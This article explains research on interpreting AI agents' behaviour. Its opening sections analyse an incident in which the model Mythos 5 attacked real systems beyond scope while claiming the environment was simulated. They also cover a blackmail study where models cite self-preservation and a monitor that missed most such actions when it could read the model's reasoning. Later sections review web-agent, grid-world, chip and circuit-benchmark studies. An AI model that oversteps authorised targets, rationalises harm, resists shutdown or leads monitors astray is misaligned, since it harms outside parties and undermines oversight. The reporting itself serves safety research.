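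In 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. In 44 of these (19%), the activation reader's description contained a signal that the environment was real, though the surrounding text contained no such signal. For instance, as the model filled in what it called a simulated payment page, the description mentioned that a real checkout page had loaded.

"Real" in such a description could mean only that the page worked and was not an error message. The 19% also comes without a baseline from actual simulations. If the same reader gave similar signals when the model was in a simulation, the figure would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

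The researchers then applied the reader to 2,430 answers that described the model's actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the reader's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these phrases may just describe the text accurately, because the model was writing an argument for its view and would probably have continued afterwards.

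The team did look for a comparison in another model's answers. In 225 answers, that model said it would not act against a real target. It carried on anyway in 210 of them, and the reader found signs of rationalisation in 10 of those 210. The reader found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if the comparison used only the 15 answers where the model didn't carry on, there would be no signs about half the time even if the underlying rate were 5%.

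Anthropic calls all of this weak evidence, since activation readers can produce false readings, and gives it some weight only because both tools agree with the model's answers. The assessment reports no steering, so the readings remain correlations. A causal test equivalent to overwriting the arrows in the Sokoban network would strengthen or weaken whatever represents "this is real" at action 67 and count how often the model still went ahead.

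Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and activation readings, which are sensitive to details of the set-up. That ranking suits a general audit better than this question, because the July error came from trusting the model's written reasoning, and only the reruns could show that a large change in what the model said left its actions almost unchanged.

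### Two models that treated reality differently

The September assessment covers two more models in depth. One was an unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, which broke into an outside system after its assigned target shut down. Unlike Mythos 5, it tested whether the internet was real. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to do so and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while separate instances that saw each piece alone treated 66% that way.

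Late in the episode, Claude Mythos 5 recognised the name of a real company and stopped, partly because the name was evidence against its sincere belief that it was in a simulation. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in 5.5% of reruns, and it never did when they replaced the real name with a made-up one. The restraint in the original run was therefore an unlikely outcome, and anyone who had read only that transcript would have thought the model much more cautious than it was.

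Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Asked whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time, and it said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. The researchers could therefore test the two beliefs separately. A domain record showing an established business barely changed how often it engaged with the target, from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero.

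So the belief that guided Opus 4.7's actions was about permission. This suggests another way to read the scope reminders and the "DO NOT ATTACK" section in the tests of Mythos 5. Mythos 5's actions may have depended less on whether it believed its targets were real than on whether it believed anyone had put them off limits.

### How far to trust the reruns

These edits all changed the model's surroundings or instructions. None removed the model's own claim that it was in a simulation and then checked whether the model still took the same action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) developed a test of this kind for written reasoning.

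The researchers ran four reasoning models through a blackmail scenario and collected 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each. For each sentence of the reasoning, they generated 100 continuations from the point just before it. They kept only the continuations that never expressed the sentence's idea, because models often return to an idea after it has been removed. Then they compared the outcomes with those of continuations that kept the sentence.

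Removing statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, hardly changed what the models did. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the stated motive was probably more of a rationalisation than a cause. They selected continuations in which the removed idea never returned, and these may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison isn't quite a randomised experiment. But the same procedure at action 67 would come closer than anything yet reported to showing whether "this is a simulation" affected the model's behaviour.

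The same study gives a reason for caution about handwritten edits. Sentences the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had almost no effect when inserted into a model's reasoning. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely. The handwritten sentences often seemed out of place, and the models ignored or soon overrode them.

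A realism cue that fits badly with the rest of a transcript could fail for the same reason. The rise to 88% shows that Mythos 5 did notice the cues, but it may have discounted them. Inserting text can also change a model's behavior regardless of what the text says. When Anthropic started the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence, the model backed off in 14% of reruns instead of 5.5%. When the sentence asserted that the situation was real, the model backed off in every rerun.

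Longer reruns are harder to interpret because the researchers can't send the model back onto the live internet. Another Claude model wrote the tool outputs instead, so the model under test really was in a simulation. If those outputs looked artificial, its doubts about reality would have been justified, and later turns could have undone the effect of a realism cue. Reruns from the middle of a transcript also include everything the model has already done, so they can show what keeps a course of action going but not what started it.

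Language models also did most of the grading, and people checked only some of their judgements. The rates also depend heavily on what is counted. At action 67, Mythos 5 took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of the five-turn reruns, but in a separate comparison of models, it went ahead in about 77% of one-turn reruns from the same point. For this reason, Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in absolute rates. If a grader is too strict or too lenient in every condition, that can't easily explain why the frequency of a statement changed by 77 points while the frequency of an action stayed about the same.

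### Which hypothesis fits?

The sincere-belief hypothesis is probably right that Mythos 5 leaned towards thinking its surroundings were simulated, given the prompt and its training. In Anthropic's later simulated version of the exercise, it did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in every harmful run it described the whole environment or the people and bots in it as fake. A sincere belief that followed the evidence should have weakened over the episode, and stronger hints should have made the model more careful, but neither happened.

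The evidence that Claude Mythos 5 knew it was not in a simulation is the weakest. It consists mainly of the early admissions, the effect of a promise of privacy, and readings with innocent explanations. The researchers found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and plainly telling it the truth changed what it did.

The hypothesis that it hardly mattered to the model whether it was in a simulation best explains its behavior across the range of evidence it actually encountered. The hypothesis fails only when someone settles the question completely or almost completely. The most likely explanation is therefore a mixture in which the model had a plan, favored a description of the world that permitted it, and gave up that description only when it could no longer maintain it.

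Mythos 5 could have come to the conclusion that it was in a simulation through biased reasoning, without secretly believing otherwise. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose transcripts where the model followed the hint without mentioning it, then added longer and longer portions of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The pull towards the wrong answer usually built up gradually, with no single sentence responsible, and hinted reasoning contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. A similar drift over hundreds of actions could leave Mythos 5 with a conclusion that it hadn't honestly tested but wasn't knowingly faking.

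Other researchers can check this account because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to further transcripts and to staff. Järviniemi and colleagues are also sharing the AISI transcripts with METR. Outside review matters because Anthropic trained the model, chose which points to resample and designed the graders.

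The model's statements affected a monitor more clearly than they affected the model's own actions. Anthropic ran the incident through one of its offline monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the actions and their results.

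## Web agents that name page elements that do not exist: a search for a circuit that fell short

The investigation of Mythos 5 relied mostly on rerunning transcripts. The parts of the network responsible for a simpler failure in a small open model should be easier to find, but so far researchers have only a partial explanation.

A web agent reads a description of a web page, clicks a link or types into a box, and then reads the resulting page. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) asked one to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-selling site CarMax. The agent tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but no such box was available. It could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top of the page instead.

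The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, and worked on live websites for up to ten actions per task. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps, a list of available actions, and firm instructions to choose only from that list. Over 300 episodes, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were not on the list.

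Aghzal and colleagues count all of these as hallucinated elements, although their definition would also cover a mistake in copying a real element's name. Most often, the model invented an element such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". Using the logit lens, they found that layer 24 often predicted the Chinese word for "search" before later layers switched to English. The model seems to have selected searching as its next action, whether or not the page allowed it.

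### A hypothesis from question answering

The suspected mechanism came from *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models that receive an accurate document and still contradict it. According to the paper, certain attention heads copy information from the document, while late feed-forward layers add knowledge stored during training. The model hallucinates when the stored knowledge outweighs the copied information. In a web agent, the knowledge that shopping sites usually have a search box would outweigh the list of elements on the current page.

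Sun and colleagues found that disturbing the suspected heads and layers in Llama 2 7B made correct answers less likely than disturbing other components did. This shows that interfering with these components can spoil a correct answer, but errors that occur without such interference may have another cause. Their measure of how well a head uses the document was also higher for truthful answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, which gives little reason to single out a few heads.

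### Disturbing components one at a time, then together

Aghzal and colleagues started with actions the model had gotten right. At the point where the model was about to write the label that identifies an element, they amplified one feed-forward layer tenfold or added random noise to one attention head. Changing most heads or layers had little effect on whether the model wrote a valid label.

Some disturbances did cause errors, but these looked unlike the natural ones. When the researchers amplified layer 15 tenfold, a valid label turned into gibberish ("VA R-1000000000..."), whereas the natural error "Search make, model, or keyword" is a sensible label for a box that does not exist. They conclude that no single component contributes much to the natural errors. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because amplifying a layer tenfold pushes it far outside its normal range. A layer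 that makes the model more likely to write "Search" at ordinary strength could easily produce gibberish at ten times that strength.

They then tried Sun and colleagues' remedy, which strengthens heads and weakens feed-forward layers at the same time. The best of more than 40 settings tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of feed-forward layers 22 to 24. It repaired 8.9% of the bad actions and broke 2.4% of the good ones. At those rates, the share of bad actions in the whole data set would fall only from 32.6% to about 31.3%.

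They had more success with a probe trained on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted bad actions with an AUC of 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen bad action scored higher than a randomly chosen good one 80% of the time. The researchers then trained probes at later points and steered the model along the probes' directions towards valid actions.

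| Edit | Point in the output | Bad actions repaired | Good actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting for heads and feed-forward layers | Start of the label | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, with the heads in layer 27 also tripled | Start of the label | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Probe direction, layer 18 | End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Probe direction, layer 17 | Start of the code that picks out the element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
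| Probe direction, layer 18 | Start of the label | 46.3% | 10.1% |

So steering along a single direction in one layer can prevent most of these errors. But an action counts as repaired if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task, so the direction may just make the model copy something from the list. Judging from the percentages, the steering test also covered only 41 bad actions, and the researchers report no comparison with random directions.

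The direction depends partly on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of JSON, the repair rate fell from 85.4% to 58.1%. They also tried a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, but most of the features that best separated bad actions from good ones had no clear connection to the errors.

### What the failed repairs do and don't rule out

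If a few late layers caused most of these errors by overpowering the heads that read the list, weakening those layers and strengthening those heads should have repaired far more than 8.9% of them. The result is good evidence against that hypothesis for this model, but weaker evidence against small circuits in general, mainly because the researchers intervened so late.

The prompt required the model to write a one-sentence thought and then an action. By the time the model reached the label in the CarMax example, it had already written that it would type into a box with a particular placeholder text, so changing the label at that point could not have led it to click "Shop". A small circuit could have determined the choice earlier, perhaps during the thought, with the later layers filling in the details.

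The steering results fit this explanation, since steering also worked much less well at the label (46.3%) than a few tokens earlier (85.4%). The gap between the two methods also looks smaller when the 8.9% is compared with steering at the same point, which is the fair comparison.

The bad actions may also have several causes. If some come from expecting a search box and others from miscopying a long label, a repair aimed at one cause would not fix the others, even if each cause had its own small circuit. Tripling a whole head is a crude edit, because the same head may carry both useful and misleading information. Other parts of the network may compensate for whatever the experimenter weakens.

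### Three assumptions about agents

In an earlier version of the work, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (May 2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues attributed such difficulties to long tasks themselves. They argued that the usual search for circuits makes three assumptions that agents violate. The November version lists only the first two.

**The cause sits in a few places.** In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a researcher knows that "keys" determines the verb. A web agent's prompt has no such obvious place to look. When Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the list of actions, the model's probability of writing "Search" fell to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they added noise to the task description. So the list matters even when the model invents an element, but they couldn't tell which property of the list was responsible.

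The source of the information also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same label earlier in the episode. Adding noise to the list didn't change its choice in those steps, because it could copy the label from its own history. An average over all steps would mix these with the steps where the agent relied on the list. Sorting the steps by the label's source, as the researchers did, partly solves this problem.

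Activation patching needs two runs that differ in only one respect, but an agent's prompt and surroundings change after every action. To create a matched pair, the researchers removed the agent's chosen action from the list and ran the step again. The agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages shared about half their words.

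The 38% look quite usable, although the researchers see this as a failure to build usable pairs. In each, the task, page and history are the same, one item is missing from the list, and the model goes from a valid action to an invented one. That is close to what patching requires. The later divergence rules out swapping activations between the two runs further on, but it doesn't matter for explaining the choice at that step. Keeping only these pairs would limit the conclusions to similar cases, as the selection of puzzles did in the chess studies.

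Aghzal and colleagues give the example of a website before and after an update. The agent may compute exactly the same thing both times and succeed only once, so nothing inside the model explains the difference in outcome. But to explain why the agent chose an action, the only outside information researchers need is what the agent saw when it chose, and they can save that even on a live site.

An error can also begin several steps before anyone notices it. If the agent makes a wrong decision at step t − k, the next k steps may all run properly, and an analyst who examines step t will be examining the wrong step. In one example, the task is to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com. The agent searches Google for his statistics without mentioning ESPN, clicks on his name and ends up on Wikipedia. The error began with the search query, although the click looks like the mistake.

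It is unclear how often web agents fail in this way. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), a behavioural study, found that the main bottleneck was carrying out individual steps rather than high-level planning. The model invents each page element within one response, with the correct options in its prompt, so these errors aren't a clear case of long-range failure. The small repair rate is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers could trace a mistake that develops over many steps.

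### A grid world with a readable map

Two studies in simpler settings seem at first to have got further. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate to a goal on grids from 7×7 to 15×15. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, so the agent had nothing to remember or discover. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference to its performance.

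The researchers trained probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network got up to 75.7% of squares right, while a linear probe got 39.1% on the same grids. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but they often marked several neighbouring squares as well, and they missed many walls.

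On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Comparing the decoded maps with equally inaccurate random ones would show how many. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves fitted the real grid, slightly more than the 82.5% that fitted the decoded one.

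Another set of probes predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. The best one got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the same probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because a walk across a grid often repeats the same move. To check that the probes weren't solving the grids themselves, the researchers varied the size of the probes, and the largest did not consistently do best.

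They then tested whether the readable information controlled the agent's moves. They built pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both, and patched activations from one run into the other. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once always changed it when they patched the grid or the token just before the answer. In 144 control cases where the same move was best in both grids, patching left the move unchanged.

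This result is much like the web study's. Probes could detect relevant information, but narrow edits to the network had little or no effect. Patching the grid in every layer is close to showing the model the other grid, so its success reveals little about the mechanism. But the researchers tried patching only three individual layers, and patching a group of neighbouring layers might have worked.

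### "Success" directions in text-based worlds

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, looked for a direction that indicates whether an agent is on course to succeed. They trained Llama 2 7B on expert demonstrations in two text-based environments. In ScienceWorld the agent carries out simple experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household chores.

A final score can't show which steps were good, so the researchers estimated each step's value by having the agent finish the episode from that step many times and averaging the results. They labelled a step as a success if its value looked typical of known successes and atypical of known failures, and as a failure if the reverse was true. They set the thresholds to keep each kind of labelling error below 10%. Then they trained a separate linear probe for each layer and time step.

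On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the reported probes were between 83% and 100% accurate. On unfamiliar ones, all but one scored at least 73%. In ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. These figures overstate how well the probes work, because steps with ambiguous values received no label, which left the easier cases. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases per time step. With so few cases, 60% accuracy could easily be due to chance.

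In ScienceWorld, the probes already scored 100% at step 2, although the agent only acknowledges its instructions at step 1. The probes may therefore be detecting the task's difficulty rather than how well the agent is doing. To separate the two, researchers could compare good and bad steps within the same task.

The researchers also steered the ScienceWorld agent once, at step 3, along a direction from failure to success. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three methods that use more compute to sample more answers or train the model further. On a few hundred test tasks, a 1.1% gain is a handful of extra successes. Kaur and colleagues report no random directions for comparison and call the result preliminary. The gain is too small to show that the direction controls success, let alone how.

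### The tasks, the models or the methods?

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All of them found useful information in the activations, but none traced the computation that produced an action. Much of the remaining difference comes from the methods. "Few places" can mean a few heads and layers, or one direction at one point in the text. The web errors don't meet the first definition but come fairly close to meeting the second. The Sokoban researchers did find a circuit, but in a much smaller network that was unusually easy to interpret.

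The task matters mostly because it determines how easily researchers can build matched pairs. Long agent prompts don't by themselves prevent this. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compared carefully matched requests inside such prompts and found a localised direction for deciding whether to use a tool, which carried over to other tools and subjects. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examined the choice between tools. It averaged the activations for a few example requests per tool, and adding the difference between two averages switched the model from one tool to the other. Single decisions like these, with known alternatives, are much easier to study than an open-ended choice on a live website.

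The three main studies each used a different model, so we don't yet know how much the choice of model affected the results. Kaur and colleagues also trained their model specifically for its tasks, which may have made success and failure easier to separate. Running Qwen in the grid world, or gpt-oss-20b on the web tasks, with the same probes and edits would help distinguish the effects of the model from those of the task.

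Researchers could test the web errors more directly by saving the pages, collecting the pairs in which removing one action makes the model invent another, and patching activations while the model writes its thought instead of when it reaches the label. They could also increase every head's attention to the list, as *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) did for chosen parts of the prompt in its study of wrong tool choices. If this removed most of the invented elements, too little attention to the list would be a likely cause. If the model still wrote "Search", it would probably be reading the list and inventing the element anyway.

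## Checking the methods where the answer is known

The web-agent study did not establish whether the model lacked a small circuit for inventing page elements or the methods had missed one. Running the same methods on another model would not settle this, because nobody knows the right answer there either. Methods can also produce a neat account of a mechanism that does not exist. To measure both kinds of error, researchers need systems they already understand by other means.

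Researchers can study a machine that people designed, or train a network to contain a circuit they chose. When they can do neither, they can still change something, measure how the behaviour responds, and check whether a method would have predicted the response.

### Neuroscience on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers had already worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect by photographing it under a microscope. The simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment, a far more complete record than anyone has of a brain. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

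Electrical engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these run a program one instruction at a time. A good method should lead a researcher towards that description.

The experimenters first disabled transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 others it stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest made no difference.

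The experiment shows that removing any one of some of those 186 transistors stops Donkey Kong from starting but not the other two games. That is a causal effect, but it does not make them "Donkey Kong transistors", because each belongs to a simple part, such as an adder, that any program can use. It is a mistake to name a part after the behaviour that its loss disrupts. Testing more games would probably have exposed this mistake, since a part that one game in three needs is likely to matter for many others.

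Jonas and Kording also drew tuning curves, which show how the activity of a cell, or here a transistor, varies with some property of a stimulus. They plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but they knew from the chip's design that the five they picked out were not directly related to it. They suspect these transistors seemed tuned because both brightness and transistor activity changed between stages of the game. A trend common to all the runs could have misled the Llama study in the same way.

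Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as if the transistors worked independently, but a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, although on the chip they are only by-products of the computation.

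Jonas and Kording then tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another signal beyond what that other signal's own past provides. Some of the links it found were correct, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall the method failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. A researcher who did not already know the chip could not have told the correct links from the incorrect ones.

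### Is the chip a fair test?

The idea behind the study is older. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All those with no working display have a damaged video card, so the card must be necessary for the display. This is true, but it doesn't explain how the card works.

One objection to comparing the chip with a brain is that the two may be organised differently. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain as it does the chip. If it can't, Jonas and Kording held the methods to a standard that may not apply to brains. They accept that brains are noisier, more varied and far more parallel, and advise caution about generalising, but argue that many of the differences should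 make the chip easier to analyse. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering and questions whether examining the parts is the best way to infer the processes behind behaviour.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge a more important limitation of their experiments. They tested what they call the "naïve use" of these methods, on a chip that was only starting up whole games. They would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had also controlled the program, for example by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could also have searched for one.

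Researchers who study neural networks often write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and test hypotheses about particular variables. The chip study is therefore strong evidence against unguided ablation and against inferring function from correlations, but much weaker evidence against the arrow edits in Sokoban or the patches in the chess network.

### Planting a circuit in a network

Chips and neural networks differ, so a method could fail on one and work on the other. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built a closer test from 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, they started from short programs that an existing tool can compile directly into a transformer. Compiled transformers look quite unlike trained ones, and most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained new networks to follow the same programs.

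During training, the researchers repeatedly copied activations from one run into another and rewarded the network for responding as the program would. With this training alone, a network whose circuit should compute 3x + 2 can still give the right answers while computing part of the answer outside the circuit. So the researchers also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised the network if its output changed.

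They then compared automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components it can switch off. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, performed poorly. A version that averages the gradients over several steps did nearly as well as ACDC.

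*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a similar network with a planted circuit for a standard naming task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the network should answer "Mary". Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. The score, an AUC like the web-agent probe's, measures how well the ranking separates the planted circuit's connections from the rest. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

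The benchmark also covers ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. There, the test is whether a circuit behaves like the whole network when the experimenters replace everything outside it. They call this faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the network prefers the correct answer to the alternative, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the whole network has f = 1. To compare methods, Mueller and colleagues add up the distance |1 − f| over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best score.

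| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Naming task, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Naming task, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, refined version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, plain version | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
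| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching is among the best methods on GPT-2 but the worst on the planted circuit, even though it directly measures what attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and add that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. Too few examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since noise should pull a score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28. It is hard to say more with only one planted circuit. The ranking of methods also varies between tests, as plain attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench's many small programs but reasonably well on this planted circuit.

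Newer methods have improved the scores on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples of the data. On the naming task it scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen, but it scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where several older methods scored below 0.2. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the RelP method came first on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and second on the other two. None of the shared task's new entries has a score on the planted circuit, where 0.81 remained the best result.

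### Looking for a variable that may not exist

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular variable. For example, a network that adds the way people do on paper has to carry a 1 when it computes 17 + 25. The experimenters run 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copy the part of the activations that supposedly stores the carry into the run for 17 + 25. If they have found the right part, the answer changes from 42 to 32.

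The best of the original methods, distributed alignment search, trains directions in activation space to make such swaps succeed. It averaged 54% success across layers for the carry in Llama 3.1 and 31% in Gemma 2, which was no better than chance for Gemma 2. It did much better on other variables, such as which answer is correct in a multiple-choice question.

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw activations. When the researchers looked for how Llama 3.1 represents a city's continent, distributed alignment search averaged 75%, compared with 68% for a selection of raw activations and 64% for a selection of autoencoder features. Swapping the whole set of activations scored lowest, at 53%. Two newer methods in the shared task reached 83% and 84%.

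These scores are harder to interpret than the one for the planted circuit. The low score for the carry may mean that the methods failed, or that Llama and Gemma don't carry when they add. A high score can also mislead. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn to compute the variable on its own and then appear to find it in a model that never used it. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only in a network whose mechanism is known, and the networks with planted mechanisms are still very simple. Gupta and colleagues did not use their networks to test sparse autoencoders, because each network performs only one task and so has too few features.

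### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness scores can also mislead because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. The circuit then runs under conditions that never occur in the intact network, and it can score well because it tolerates the replacements.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for cases where the usual faithfulness score favors the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of same-size circuits on new prompts. In most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if its answers agreed more often with the intact model's. Among circuits that discovery methods produced for four language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs. In InterpBench networks, some candidate circuits scored higher than the known mechanism.

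The score's reliability depended heavily on how the researchers replaced the signals. In one task, the model has to complete a year so that its last two digits exceed those of a starting year, and the better circuit does this more often. Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit for this task. The score was higher for the worse of two variants in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when the researchers set the signals to zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026) also warns that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. In 100 selected cases where the wrong preference persisted, restoring some of the intact network's signals reversed it in 96, which is good evidence that the altered conditions contribute to the problem.

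Geng and colleagues also had to replace signals when they tested the circuits' answers, so their "better" circuit is not necessarily the true one. Some reversals are near ties, but others are not. In the year task, the variant that the score wrongly preferred was only about one percentage point less accurate on average when the replacements came from other prompts, but more than 25 points less accurate when they were zeros.

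### CHIVE: measuring what an edit does

Planted circuits can't show whether a method helps to explain the varied behaviour of a full-sized chat model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a test for this that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. They used the measured effects of edits to the prompt. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

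1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for something unexpected that happens in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model uses the question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
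4. **Verify.** A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high ratings.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, "max" and then adds "min". So randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Gemma was evidently relying on the names of the inputs, because when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code hardly changed the error rate, and with a comment explaining what the inputs really did, it was still 73%.

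Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of edits as the truth, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discard edits in between. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without, chance alone will rarely move the rate by more than about 25 points, so the labels for edits that change the behaviour should be very reliable.

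The edits without an effect are hard to spot, because the agent had picked each one as worth testing. The researchers also filtered out vague mechanisms, effects that didn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs".

### Predictions with and without the tools

Next, another language model predicted whether each claim was true. It always saw the transcript and a description of the edit. In some conditions it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were two activation readers (an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder) and a sparse autoencoder with named features. The predictor could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have let it run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

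The score is again an AUC, this time for telling true claims from false ones.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

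None of the three predictors did better with any tool than with the transcript, and Gemini did clearly worse with two of the tools. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the two activation readers, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

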